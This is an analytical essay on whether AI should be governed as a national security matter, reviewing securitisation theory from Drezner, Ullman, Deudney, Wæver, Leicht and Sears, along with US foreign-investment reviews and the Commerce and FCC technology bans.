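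New administrations mostly keep the list of national security threats they inherit, even when the party in power changes. The Biden administration, for example, retained Trump's emphasis on competition with China and Russia. Drezner's main exception is Russia, which disappeared from the strategy documents after the Cold War and later had to be added back.

When national security is defined too broadly, officials lose sight of what matters most. Drezner writes that "if everything is defined as national security, nothing is a national security priority". He says the National Security Strategy is often little more than a box-checking exercise, and notes that administrations have neglected dangers named in their own strategies. Listing many threats did not prepare the United States for the September 11 attacks, COVID-19 or Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023.

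These failures support Drezner's claim that listing a danger does little to prepare for it. They are weaker evidence that a shorter list would have worked better. Pandemics had been on the list for years before 2020, so the failure was in preparing for them, and a government with fewer stated priorities might have left them out.

Drezner accepts that most of the listed dangers are real and that officials will seldom remove any. His remedies therefore concern order more than length:

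- **Timing.** Officials would sort issues by urgency. Drezner treats terrorism and Russia as immediate, AI and China's rise as medium-term, and climate change as a problem whose greatest effects lie further off.
- **Type of response.** They would state whether an issue calls for proactive measures, defensive ones or both.
- **An annual scorecard.** The government would publicly rank its concerns each year, which would let it lower an issue's priority without dismissing it.

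The timing test would need frequent revision. Drezner called AI a medium-term concern in August 2024, and less than two years later the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies were talking about a timescale of months. A scorecard is also risky because adversaries can read it. Drezner recalls that in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly described an American defence perimeter that left out Korea, and that North Korea invaded the South less than six months later. Agencies would also fight over their rankings for the same reasons they now fight to stay on the list. Still, a public ranking would force officials to say what they are willing to give lower priority, which they can avoid doing when they use the label.

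### Ford's objection and a worked chain

*The Inflation of "National Security"* (Ford, 2010) explains why officials can so easily label issues as national security. During the Obama years, campaigners called childhood obesity a national security threat because it left fewer young people fit to enlist. Ford, who describes himself as "quite hawkish" on genuine threats, replied with an invented argument of the same kind, that mobile phones threaten national security because drivers distracted by them cause crashes and people disabled in crashes cannot join the army.

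Neither argument is strictly false, and Ford concedes that officials sometimes overlook real security problems. But the effects are too slight and indirect to justify using scarce security resources, and the same reasoning could turn nearly any social problem into a security issue. Ford also worries that treating an issue as a security matter can weaken democratic control over it, because Americans allow a president more freedom to act alone on security than on health or education. The essay is openly partisan, but the Canadian steel case shows that Ford's own side of politics makes the same kind of argument.

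Someone could argue that biased hiring software threatens national security by keeping talented engineers out of the defence industry. The probabilities below are illustrative guesses with no data behind them, and each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Illustrative probability of this step | Probability that the chain gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used software wrongly rejects many good engineers who apply to defence suppliers | 50% | 50% |
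| The suppliers fail to find equally good engineers elsewhere | 20% | 10% |
| The weaker workforce seriously delays an important weapon | 20% | 2% |
| The armed forces have no adequate substitute when they need one | 30% | 0.6% |
| An adversary gains a military advantage it would not otherwise have had | 10% | 0.06% |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 1 chance in 1,700. In a shorter chain, again with illustrative numbers, a hostile intelligence service obtains a capable AI model (80 per cent), uses it to find a way into a classified network before the defenders close it (50 per cent), and steals secrets that matter (50 per cent). The probability of all three steps is 20 per cent, more than 300 times that of the longer chain.

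The totals depend heavily on the guesses. Doubling every probability in the table raises the result to almost 2 per cent, 32 times the original figure, so an advocate could make the chain look much stronger without adding any facts. Whatever the guesses, though, every uncertain step lowers the total. Even if each of the five steps were 80 per cent likely, the whole chain would have only a one-in-three chance of happening.

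Even a small chance of losing a war may deserve attention, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. A harm may also reach the state by several routes at once, which makes its total probability higher than that of any single route. But an advocate who relies on this argument has to describe the other routes, not merely suppose that they exist.

The table also shows how little the security argument adds. The rejected engineers are treated unjustly at the first step, and a regulator can act on that without believing any of the later steps. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports that the political scientist Marc Levy similarly thought the security label would change neither the analysis of ozone depletion nor the remedy. He suggested that the American response in the late 1980s may have been so effective partly because people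 saw the problem as one of public health and dangerous chemicals.

### Ullman's wider definition

The best argument for a broad definition is that a government that defines security in military terms will prepare for the wrong dangers if the gravest ones are not military. *New Security Thinking* (Florini and Simmons, 1998), a review of the North American literature, observes that people often use "security" to mean whatever deserves the state's time and money. During the Cold War, the National Security Council dealt largely with military issues, and the United States allocated its development aid largely on geopolitical grounds.

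Richard Ullman proposed a definition of national security threats in a 1983 article that many scholars regard as the start of the modern debate. He counted an event or series of events as a threat if it could drastically and fairly quickly degrade the quality of life of a state's inhabitants, or if it could significantly narrow the choices open to the government or to people, companies and other groups within the state. His examples included resource scarcity and pressures for migration.

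The quality-of-life condition is stricter than it looks. An AI-assisted attack that cut off a region's electricity for weeks would meet it, but hiring software that slowly worsened inequality probably would not. The condition about choices is much looser. A country that depended on one foreign company for the AI behind its hospitals and banks might well have fewer choices, but so might a company that faces a new tax or a powerful competitor. Whether such cases qualify depends largely on the word "significantly", which Ullman leaves to judgment.

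By 1995 Ullman had changed his mind about the label, though he still thought the problems were important. If "national security" covered every serious danger, he reasoned, people would need another term for the threat of foreign armies. He now thought that applying the label to a problem whose solution was unlikely to involve the state's "organs of violence" achieved "nothing except obfuscation". Under this test, the label depends on the remedy rather than the harm. The test would exclude most of the regulation Abiri defends on security grounds, and it may exclude too much, since updating a router's firmware involves no violence even when Russian military intelligence is exploiting the flaw.

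Donohue defines national security as the laws and policies that protect the national government in its efforts to defend the country, keep the public peace, repel attacks, regulate commerce and conduct foreign relations. This covers threats to the government's ability to do its work, including regulating commerce, and a harmful product does not usually impair that ability. Under her definition, a cyberattack that stopped the Treasury from collecting taxes would count, but a chatbot that gave bad tax advice would not.

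### Deudney's objection, applied to AI

The environment was the first major test of the wider definition. In 1989 Jessica Tuchman Mathews, a former National Security Council official, argued that deforestation could ruin soils and harvests and so destabilise governments. Daniel Deudney, an international relations scholar, replied in the journal *Millennium* in 1990 and in a shorter article in 1991. He accepted that environmental damage was serious but thought it had little in common with the organised violence that national security is mainly concerned with.

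He gave four reasons. Disease and accidents also kill people, but people don't normally call them security threats. Pollution crosses borders, and those who cause it often live in the same country as its victims. Armies intend to do harm, whereas most environmental damage is a side effect of ordinary activity. Military organisations are secretive, hierarchical and remote from civilian life, while protecting the environment requires nearly everyone to change how they build, farm and dispose of waste.

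Deudney also distrusted the emotions that the label arouses. The label creates urgency, but people cannot stay alarmed for decades, and governments in a hurry often choose bad solutions. He cited the American synthetic fuels programme of the 1970s as an example. He doubted that scarcity would lead to many wars, because states could buy resources more cheaply than they could conquer them and industry could increasingly find substitutes.

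*Reading Old Magazines* (2009), from the American security think tank CNAS, disputes the last point, arguing that military equipment relies on some minerals that manufacturers cannot easily replace. It concludes that Mathews won the debate, since Congress and the Pentagon had come to treat the environment as a security issue. That shows that Mathews's usage prevailed, but a supporter of the narrow view would call it another example of Drezner's ratchet.

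Many AI harms closely fit Deudney's description of pollution. The maker of biased hiring software wants to sell a product, and its victims are often people in its own country. Fixing the bias requires employers, software companies and courts to change their ordinary practices, and secrecy would make that harder.

Hostile hacking differs from global warming on nearly every point. The GRU worked for a rival state and chose its targets. Nobody chooses where global warming does its damage, but an intelligence service can use an AI model to attack a particular ministry and try again if the first attempt fails. Deudney's objection therefore excludes only some uses of AI from national security.

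Some cases fall between the two. The same model can help an engineer repair a program and a spy break into it, so restricting the model affects both. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems even though nobody intended an attack. Deudney's point about organisations also applies differently to AI, because civilians have to do much of the defensive work even against a foreign military's hackers. That calls for the open, widely shared response that Deudney associated with environmental protection.

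Deudney's warning about nationalism applies almost unchanged to AI and software. He feared that Americans who saw pollution as a security threat would worry more about deforestation in Brazil than about their own. A government that sees software flaws as security threats may likewise concentrate on foreign products, as the router ban does, and neglect equally serious flaws in domestic ones.

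## The case for governing AI outside the security frame

Treating a grave danger as a security matter is not always the best way to handle it. Some critics of the label accept that AI could do enormous harm, but they worry about what happens to a problem once officials treat it this way. They usually prefer ordinary legislation, civilian regulators or agreements between states.

### Wæver's case for less security

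Wæver calls for "less security, more politics!", although most people assume that more security is better. He points out that a secure country and an insecure one both face a threat, and differ only in whether they have an answer to it. A third condition, in which nobody thinks about the matter in terms of threat and defence, is better than either. France and Germany, for example, no longer plan to defend their border against each other.

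The slogan comes from Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East treated almost any contact their citizens had with the West as a danger to the state, which gave them a pretext for repression. Western supporters of détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet bloc, tried to remove that pretext. The West German chancellor Willy Brandt spoke of stabilising the status quo in order to overcome it. If Eastern leaders felt safer, they would have less excuse to treat trade, travel and human rights as security matters. Wæver thinks détente softened these societies but does not credit it with the revolutions of 1989, which happened when the ruling elites lost confidence in themselves.

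An AI policy modelled on détente might have the United States and China agree on which kinds of research, trade and investment neither would treat as hostile. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept their armies and nuclear deterrents during détente. Détente is therefore a precedent for removing some subjects from security policy while keeping others. It gives little support for removing AI-assisted espionage, because there an adversary is actually trying to break in.

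Wæver also acknowledges that the label's main attraction is its power to mobilise people. Buzan thought this power would keep the label in use for environmental problems, but he leaned towards making producers and consumers count environmental damage among their costs. Liability law could do something similar for AI by making developers pay for harm their products cause. It would work better on a careless company than on a foreign intelligence service, which no court can make pay.

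### Leicht's self-fulfilling prophecy

In early 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, took for granted that security agencies would soon play a leading part in AI. A week later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht objected that such predictions could help to make themselves true. When prominent people say that securitisation is coming, policy organisations rewrite their proposals to suit it. Money and attention follow, and people stop asking whether securitisation is a good idea and ask only how to do it well.

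Leicht identifies several groups with a reason to make the prediction. Leading AI developers could use close ties to the government to keep out newer competitors. Companies that sell AI to the military could win decades-long contracts. Safety advocates could reach Republicans who would not regulate a commercial product but might want a strategic weapon to be reliable. Others may just want a vivid way to say that AI will be very important. Leicht allows that the people making the prediction may still be right.

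Leicht then lists five costs of rapid securitisation:

1. It weakens outside scrutiny. Officials can tell experts that they know nothing of the secret capabilities, and can keep decisions about risks and benefits from the public.
2. It is very hard to reverse. Information stays secret, contractors keep their privileged position, and the Pentagon defends its budget.
3. It raises the risk of war and of unequal access to AI, because states that fear exclusion may act before a rival gains a decisive advantage.
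4. It could damage the American AI industry by reducing competition and driving away private investment.
5. It creates new safety risks, because a military race gives developers more reason to cut corners than a commercial one.

Some of these drawbacks are better supported than others. The loss of scrutiny follows almost directly from secrecy, and the government's silence about the encryption weaknesses of 2026 is an example. The claim about war is less certain, and Leicht concedes that it fails if advanced AI would destabilise relations between states however they described it. The claim about safety depends on a comparison with commercial competition, which can also be reckless.

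Much of Leicht's evidence about American policy is now out of date. Leicht saw few signs of securitisation in Washington. Defence contracts for AI were small, and when President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Leicht also considered the military value of general-purpose models marginal beside their economic value, and expected Trump's allies in the technology industry to resist heavy-handed intervention. In 2026, the Mythos test on classified systems and the order against Anthropic's foreign users undercut both judgments. Leicht's account of the industry has held up better, since private companies still build and pay for the leading models.

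These events do not settle whether the prophecy was self-fulfilling, because AI also became much better at hacking in the meantime. Better evidence would be a case in which a government treated AI as a security matter before AI had that capability. In one small example, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos.

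### How American texts talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for patterns in the language itself. They tagged passages in their 25 texts, which they call "speech acts", with 30 codes and counted them. "Security" was the most frequent, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575) and "regulation" (457). "Threat" appeared 383 times and "adversary" 255 times. They also counted how often two codes occurred together:

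| Code | Together with "risk" | Together with "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 |
| Control | 106 | 14 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 |

"Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, so most words would appear with it more often anyway. But "regulation" appeared with "risk" more than nine times as often as with "threat", while "security" appeared with "risk" only 1.6 times as often. This fits the finding that American officials use both threat logic and risk logic.

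The choice of logic seems to depend on the institution. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, referred to China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of its codes and "regulation" 3.34 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 per cent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also considered whether the difference was between the Trump and Biden administrations, but found too little evidence to say. The contrast gives critics of securitisation some support, since it suggests that a security body will describe AI in military terms. But Congress created the commission to study national security, so its military language is unsurprising.

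The study can't show how dominant security language is. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government texts that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, which helps explain why "security" came first. Long reports also add more to the totals than short statements, and the press sample came only from CNN and *The New York Times*. Most importantly, the study did not measure what governments did afterwards, so its counts do not test the conclusion that risk management leads to more lasting and cooperative policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells drew that conclusion from securitisation theory and their reading of the texts.

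### One vocabulary, three systems

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, extended the comparison to the European Union and China, using official texts from 2023 to 2025. They divided each text into overlapping windows of 15 words or fixed phrases and measured which terms kept company, using a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

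Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they never appear apart. Guo and Zhang also identified the terms with the strongest links to other well-connected terms, which they took as a sign of where each system exercises control.

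| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms closest to "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |
| Most influential terms | Conformity assessment, notified bodies (which inspect products) | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| How the state treats AI, in Guo and Zhang's reading | As a product to certify | As a system to make reliable | As infrastructure to keep stable |

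The Chinese word in the comparison, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so Chinese texts do not draw the distinction that English-speaking engineers do.

The European result offers the best support for ordinary governance because it shows that lawmakers can be alarmed about a technology without putting intelligence agencies in charge of it. European lawmakers also described AI as dangerous, but they responded with classification, documentation and inspection, much as they do for machinery and medical devices.

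Guo and Zhang are more pessimistic about international cooperation. They argue that agreement on "AI safety" will not produce compatible rules because the three powers use the same words for different things, which they call "structural incommensurability". Their evidence does not support a claim this strong, because a policy text's vocabulary depends partly on its subject. A law on product certification will naturally use many words about certification, and Chinese rules on labelling will mention content. Guo and Zhang also accept that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

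The American result is especially fragile. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows, compared with 975 for "health" in the European texts. Because the windows overlap, a single use of a word can fall within 15 of them, so the claim that Americans understand safety as robustness and reliability may rest on one sentence. The texts also include Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and the study ends before the interventions of 2026.

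Governments can agree on a specific prohibition even when their ideas of safety differ. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 despite their deep disagreements.

### Humanity or the nation

Macrosecuritisation is another way to treat AI as dangerous without treating it as a national contest. It appeals to humanity as a whole, and lesser rivalries are supposed to give way to the shared danger. The Center for AI Safety did this in 2023 when it placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that most of the statements by scientists and technical organisations in their sample took a similar approach, while government texts focused on the nation.

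Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why such appeals so often fail. The abstract of his dissertation, reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a contest between two accounts of the same danger. In one, humanity needs protection from a technology. In the other, a nation needs protection from rivals who might use it. No world government can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Sears thought that three conditions shape their choice:

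- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- how powerful the domestic groups promoting each account are, and what they want
- what political leaders believe about the threat

Sears examined atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014, and argues that efforts to protect humanity fail when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but intended to keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union would not give up its own chance of a bomb on those terms, and an arms race followed.

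Critics have used this history to argue against *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm focused on AI. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by the end of the 2020s and predicted that the US government would take charge of building it. He wrote that "the United States must win" and presented China as the main danger to the "free world". Critics say he was promoting the race he claimed to predict. If Chinese leaders believed him, they would have reason to speed up their own work or attack the American project before it succeeded. American leaders who equated a lead with survival would also find it hard to slow down for safety. The Manhattan Project continued even after it became clear that Germany would not have a bomb.

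Aschenbrenner argued for racing on safety grounds. With a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend an extra six months making a superintelligent system safe, but with a lead of one or two months it could not. His critics therefore need to explain how a slowdown would bind China as well. He needs to explain why a government that had raced for the lead would then give up part of it to work on safety, and the history of the Manhattan Project gives reason to doubt that it would.

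Sears's cases also leave it uncertain whether the national framing caused appeals to fail. Hostility between great powers may produce both nationalist language and failed cooperation, in which case different language would change little. Sears counted an appeal as a failure partly because states did not reduce the danger, so the finding that failed appeals leave humanity exposed follows partly from that definition.

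Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give a reason to think that national security motives can sometimes help. States first gave up their biological weapons programmes for national reasons, and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. The United States wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and everyone else benefited. Similarly, a rule requiring AI companies to protect their models from Chinese theft would also keep them from criminals. They think that the danger a government fears and what it does about it matter more than whether it speaks for the nation or for humanity. The convention is an imperfect model, however, because it had no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

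Some critics of securitisation also distrust the appeal to humanity. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Sears's earlier proposal for a security policy centred on human survival. They ask who would speak for humanity, and fear that powerful states would present their own interests as everyone's. They add that because a risk can be distant and uncertain, measures against every risk to the species could extend to every part of life. They cite a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose remedies for dangerous technology included global surveillance.

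This objection has less force against modest proposals. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, called for research and international rules without asking for emergency powers. Writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) also doubts that the two kinds of security can be separated, since a state cannot survive the collapse of civilisation. Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to repair their relations and move towards "common security".

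### Resilience

Agreements between great powers may take years or never come, but countries can build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, without a rival's consent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. The essay announces STABL, a research organisation that will study how society can adapt to advanced AI.

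Kapoor and colleagues use a chart to sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They place many AI company leaders among those who see the power but not the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and think that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI does. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, gives the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Hospitals and regulators could redesign the trials, but Neely notes that organisations that redesign quickly may break controls they later wish they had kept.

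Much of the case for resilience is that it works without a correct forecast. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better prepared for a Russian intrusion, a criminal's ransom demand and a faulty update. The Five Eyes cyber agencies' advice to company boards in June 2026 was largely about this kind of resilience.

One objection to relying on resilience is that AI may advance faster than society can adapt. The argument for resilience builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea of it as a separate, superintelligent species. A 2026 response, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Slow adoption by hospitals and companies also does little to slow attackers, who don't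 need clinical trials or procurement approval. Resilience also requires money and staff, and the US government has been cutting both at the agency that helps protect critical infrastructure.

Some harms do too much damage for recovery to be an adequate response. Good hospitals and stocks of vaccine would reduce the deaths from an engineered pandemic, but preventing one would be far better. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this by recommending a broad range of defences, including work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their makers intend.

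### When ordinary politics is slow or unwilling

All of these proposals require government action, which may not come. If Congress does not want to regulate a commercial industry, the security argument may be the only one that safety advocates can get it to consider.

Labeling AI a national security risk cannot make an unwilling government regulate it. The Trump administration called AI a security matter but left the vetting of new models voluntary.

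Speed is a harder problem for ordinary regulators, although they can move quickly when they already have the legal power. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after a second fatal crash. But the first crash had happened more than four months earlier, and the two crashes killed 346 people. A regulator that waits for proof of harm would act too late against an AI-assisted pathogen, so ordinary law would have to require tests and safeguards in advance.

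Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think AI could be governed outside the security frame. They point out that Biden's 2023 order made developers of large models report on their training and test results, and that regulators routinely require similar reports from drug and aircraft manufacturers. Yet Biden imposed the requirement through the Defense Production Act, a national security law, because Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports. The security route produced a rule within months, but the next president revoked it on his first day in office. An act of Congress would have taken longer to pass and been much harder to undo.

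Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect ordinary politics to have a limit. They think securitisation would probably have to come before a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI model above a certain capability. Leicht also accepts that government intervention becomes "near-necessary" at some level of capability, but does not say what that level is or how anyone would recognise it.

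## Whether the security label spreads, and whether it can be withdrawn

American officials use national security powers over business far more than they did thirty years ago. Critics call this security creep, the gradual extension of such powers to new areas. Officials usually answer that the threats have grown. In 1990 no foreign company could track millions of Americans through their phones, and now many could.

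Reviews and bans could increase because threats have grown or because the security label is spreading without a matching rise in threats, so a rising count doesn't show which explanation is right. If threats have grown, people outside the deciding agency should be able to point to intrusions, thefts or new capabilities. New measures should fall mainly on the countries and products involved, and officials should relax them when the danger passes. If the label is spreading on its own, agencies would act on weaker evidence than they once needed, or without being able to explain how the harm would reach the state. They might also use security powers to protect an industry or win a trade concession. The powers would outlast the danger that justified them, consistent with Drezner's argument that issues are added to the list of security concerns and rarely removed.

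Growing threats and creep can also occur together, since officials may gain a power in response to a real threat and later use it for something else. Secrecy makes the two harder to distinguish, because an outsider who sees no evidence for a decision cannot know whether the government has none or is withholding it.

### Fifty years of reviewing foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. President Ford created it in 1975. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2007), which cites a Treasury memorandum, the aim was to placate Congress, whose members worried about how fast oil-exporting countries were buying American assets.

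In 1988 Congress gave the president the power to block foreign takeovers. The president needs "credible evidence" that the buyer might act in a way that threatens national security, and must judge that other laws, apart from emergency powers, are inadequate. Courts cannot review that finding. By 2005 presidents had used the power only once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment*. George H. W. Bush used it in 1990 to order a Chinese state-owned company to give up Mamco, an American maker of aircraft parts. The company bought equipment for China's defence ministry.

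Congress has widened the test twice since then. In 2006 a company owned by the government of Dubai bought the operations of six American ports, which caused a public outcry. The following year Congress told the committee to consider critical infrastructure and energy supplies. The Congressional Research Service notes that this brought in economic considerations that lawmakers had specifically rejected in 1988.

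In 2018, mainly because of Chinese investment, Congress extended the committee's reach to minority stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to property near military sites. It also made some filings mandatory. Under the committee's rules, officials must now consider whether the buyer has the intent and ability to do harm, what weakness the American business has, and what would happen if the buyer exploited that weakness.

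The table shows selected years from the Congressional Research Service's counts and from CFIUS's annual report on 2025. A notice is a full filing, and a declaration is a shorter form that companies have been able to use since 2018.

| Year | Notices | Declarations | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 295 | – | 6 |
| 2003 | 41 | – | 2 |
| 2008 | 155 | – | 23 |
| 2016 | 172 | – | 79 |
| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 163 |
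| 2025 | 207 | 140 | 114 |

Companies filed more notices in 1990 than in any year since, but the committee now investigates a much larger share of them. From 1988 to 2005 it investigated 25 of 1,593 notified deals, or under 2 per cent, and in 2025 it investigated 55 per cent. Part of the rise comes from the 2007 law, which requires an investigation of many deals that involve foreign governments or critical infrastructure. Refiling also inflates recent figures. In 2025 companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them.

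The committee's activity has also fallen since 2022, with notices down 28 per cent and investigations down 30 per cent. These declines are evidence against the view that its power only grows, although the number of declarations rose in 2025. The committee imposed conditions on about 12 per cent of notices that year, the same share as in 2020. It reached fewer formal agreements on such conditions than in 2024. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a law firm's note, attributes this drop partly to gaps in government funding and partly to the Trump administration's wish to speed up investment. Presidents, however, issued four decisions in 2024 and 2025, compared with five in the previous eight years.

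Some of the filings look absurd as security matters, including recent ones involving a business in the category for bakeries and tortilla makers and another in child care. But most filings are voluntary, and a company that clears the process is generally safe from a later order to undo the deal. Odd filings are therefore better evidence of how far nervous lawyers think the power might reach than of what officials consider dangerous.

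### Grindr and the cost of blocked deals

The standard example of creep is Grindr, an American dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men. In 2019 the committee made Kunlun, a Beijing company, agree to sell its 60 per cent stake in the app. The committee gave no public reasons, but press reports suggested officials feared the Chinese government could obtain sensitive data about users who worked for the American government.

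Eichensehr and Hwang, in *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions*, see the case as part of a move away from obvious targets such as defence contractors. The Trump and Biden administrations both declared that economic security is national security, and once officials accept that, few large deals clearly fall outside the committee's concern. In 2021 the committee blocked a Chinese purchase of Magnachip, a South Korean chipmaker with no factories, employees or sales operations in the United States. Lawyers presumed that the committee claimed authority because Magnachip had incorporated in Delaware and listed its shares in New York.

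The case for treating Grindr as a security risk is stronger than it first appears. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people. An intelligence service with those records could use a dating app's messages and location data to find officials it might blackmail. The harm would reach the state in few steps, and the argument depends on a threat that had visibly grown.

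The remedy, a change of ownership, addresses the danger less well. In 2021 a Catholic news site tracked a senior priest's movements using commercially available phone data that it linked to Grindr. A foreign intelligence service could have bought similar data without owning the app. A privacy law restricting such sales would have protected officials and everyone else, whoever owned Grindr.

Eichensehr and Hwang decline to say whether the committee's expansion is justified. They note that there is no agreement on what national security requires and that the committee publishes almost nothing about individual cases. They want officials to explain what kinds of threat concern them, so that outsiders can judge whether the reviews work. In a shorter article, *National Security Creep in Cross-Border Investments* (2022), they add that discouraging deals is "not necessarily a bad thing" if those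 deals are dangerous, but that harmless deals may be discouraged too.

There is some evidence that blocking a foreign takeover reduces investment by companies similar to the target. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* (Capkun and Grazioli, 2024) examines 23 foreign bids for listed American companies that failed between 2008 and 2019 because the committee or the president opposed them. It compares companies whose products were similar to the targets' with companies whose products were not. After a block, investment by the similar companies fell by about 20 per cent, and it fell further among those that already had trouble raising money. Foreign takeovers in the same industries also declined, and domestic buyers did not make up the difference.

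Chinese buyers made 21 of the 23 bids, which fits a growing threat from one country better than a general hostility to foreign investment. But half of the blocks fell outside the industries that the 2007 law listed as critical, and most came after 2016. That could mean that the security label was spreading, or that the list had gone out of date. The sample is small, and the study measures only costs, so it cannot show whether the blocks prevented any espionage.

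### From one antivirus company to every foreign router

The Commerce Department's powers over technology supply chains are newer, and their growth is easier to follow because the department publishes its reasons. In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign threats to information and communications technology. His order let the department prohibit a purchase or other transaction if a "foreign adversary" owned, controlled or had legal power over the supplier. The transaction also had to pose an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophe for critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other "unacceptable risk" to national security or Americans' safety.

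The last phrase could cover almost anything, so the link to an adversary is the order's firmest limit. The order named no country and included only a general finding that adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in such technology for espionage. Rules issued in 2021 listed China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro government in Venezuela as adversaries.

**Kaspersky.** In June 2024 Commerce used the power for its first ban, on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer and installs frequent updates, so whoever controls it can copy data or plant malicious code. Commerce argued that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that no safeguard would remove the risk. A 2017 order had already required federal agencies to remove the software. Kaspersky denied helping any government and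 said that Commerce had relied on theoretical concerns instead of examining its products, which it had offered to let outsiders check. Commerce explained convincingly in public how Russia could use the software, but did not show that Kaspersky had knowingly helped Russian intelligence.

**Connected cars.** In January 2025 the department moved from a single company to a class of products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, applies the test of "undue or unacceptable risks" to Chinese and Russian technology in passenger cars. It covers the systems that connect a car to the outside world and the software that drives it automatically. The software restrictions start with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that if a car's software has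 a foreign link in its supply chain, the manufacturer must file a declaration at least 60 days before importing or selling the car.

The evidence Commerce gave was about what an adversary could do. Cars carry cameras, microphones and location trackers, and a hostile government with access to their software might spy on drivers or interfere with many vehicles at once. Commerce did not rely on a known attack through a Chinese car, and hardly any Chinese cars were on American roads. Acting early may still have been sensible, since removing Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American telephone networks had already installed cost an estimated $5 billion.

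The rule also protects American carmakers from Chinese competitors, as a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars already did. Its details suggest mixed motives. The Record's *US issues rule banning Chinese Russian car tech* reports that it applies to American-built cars that contain Chinese or Russian technology. Domestic manufacturers therefore bear some of the cost. But the rule also stops Chinese-owned manufacturers from selling connected cars that they build in the United States, even if the cars use American software.

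Since then the FCC has taken over much of this work. In December 2025 it put foreign-made drones on its Covered List, and the next month Commerce withdrew its own proposal to restrict Chinese drones. The FCC added foreign-made routers in March, and in June it widened its ban to older Huawei and ZTE equipment (Li, 2026, *US widens China tech ban to include legacy Huawei, ZTE equipment*). Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that these measures raise serious questions about the Commerce office's remaining purpose.

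In July the FCC voted to refuse approval to devices that contain certain components from Chinese companies it considers security risks. *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who called the vote political and short of evidence. But the vote follows closely from the original reasoning. If a Huawei part is dangerous in a Huawei device, it may be just as dangerous in another company's.

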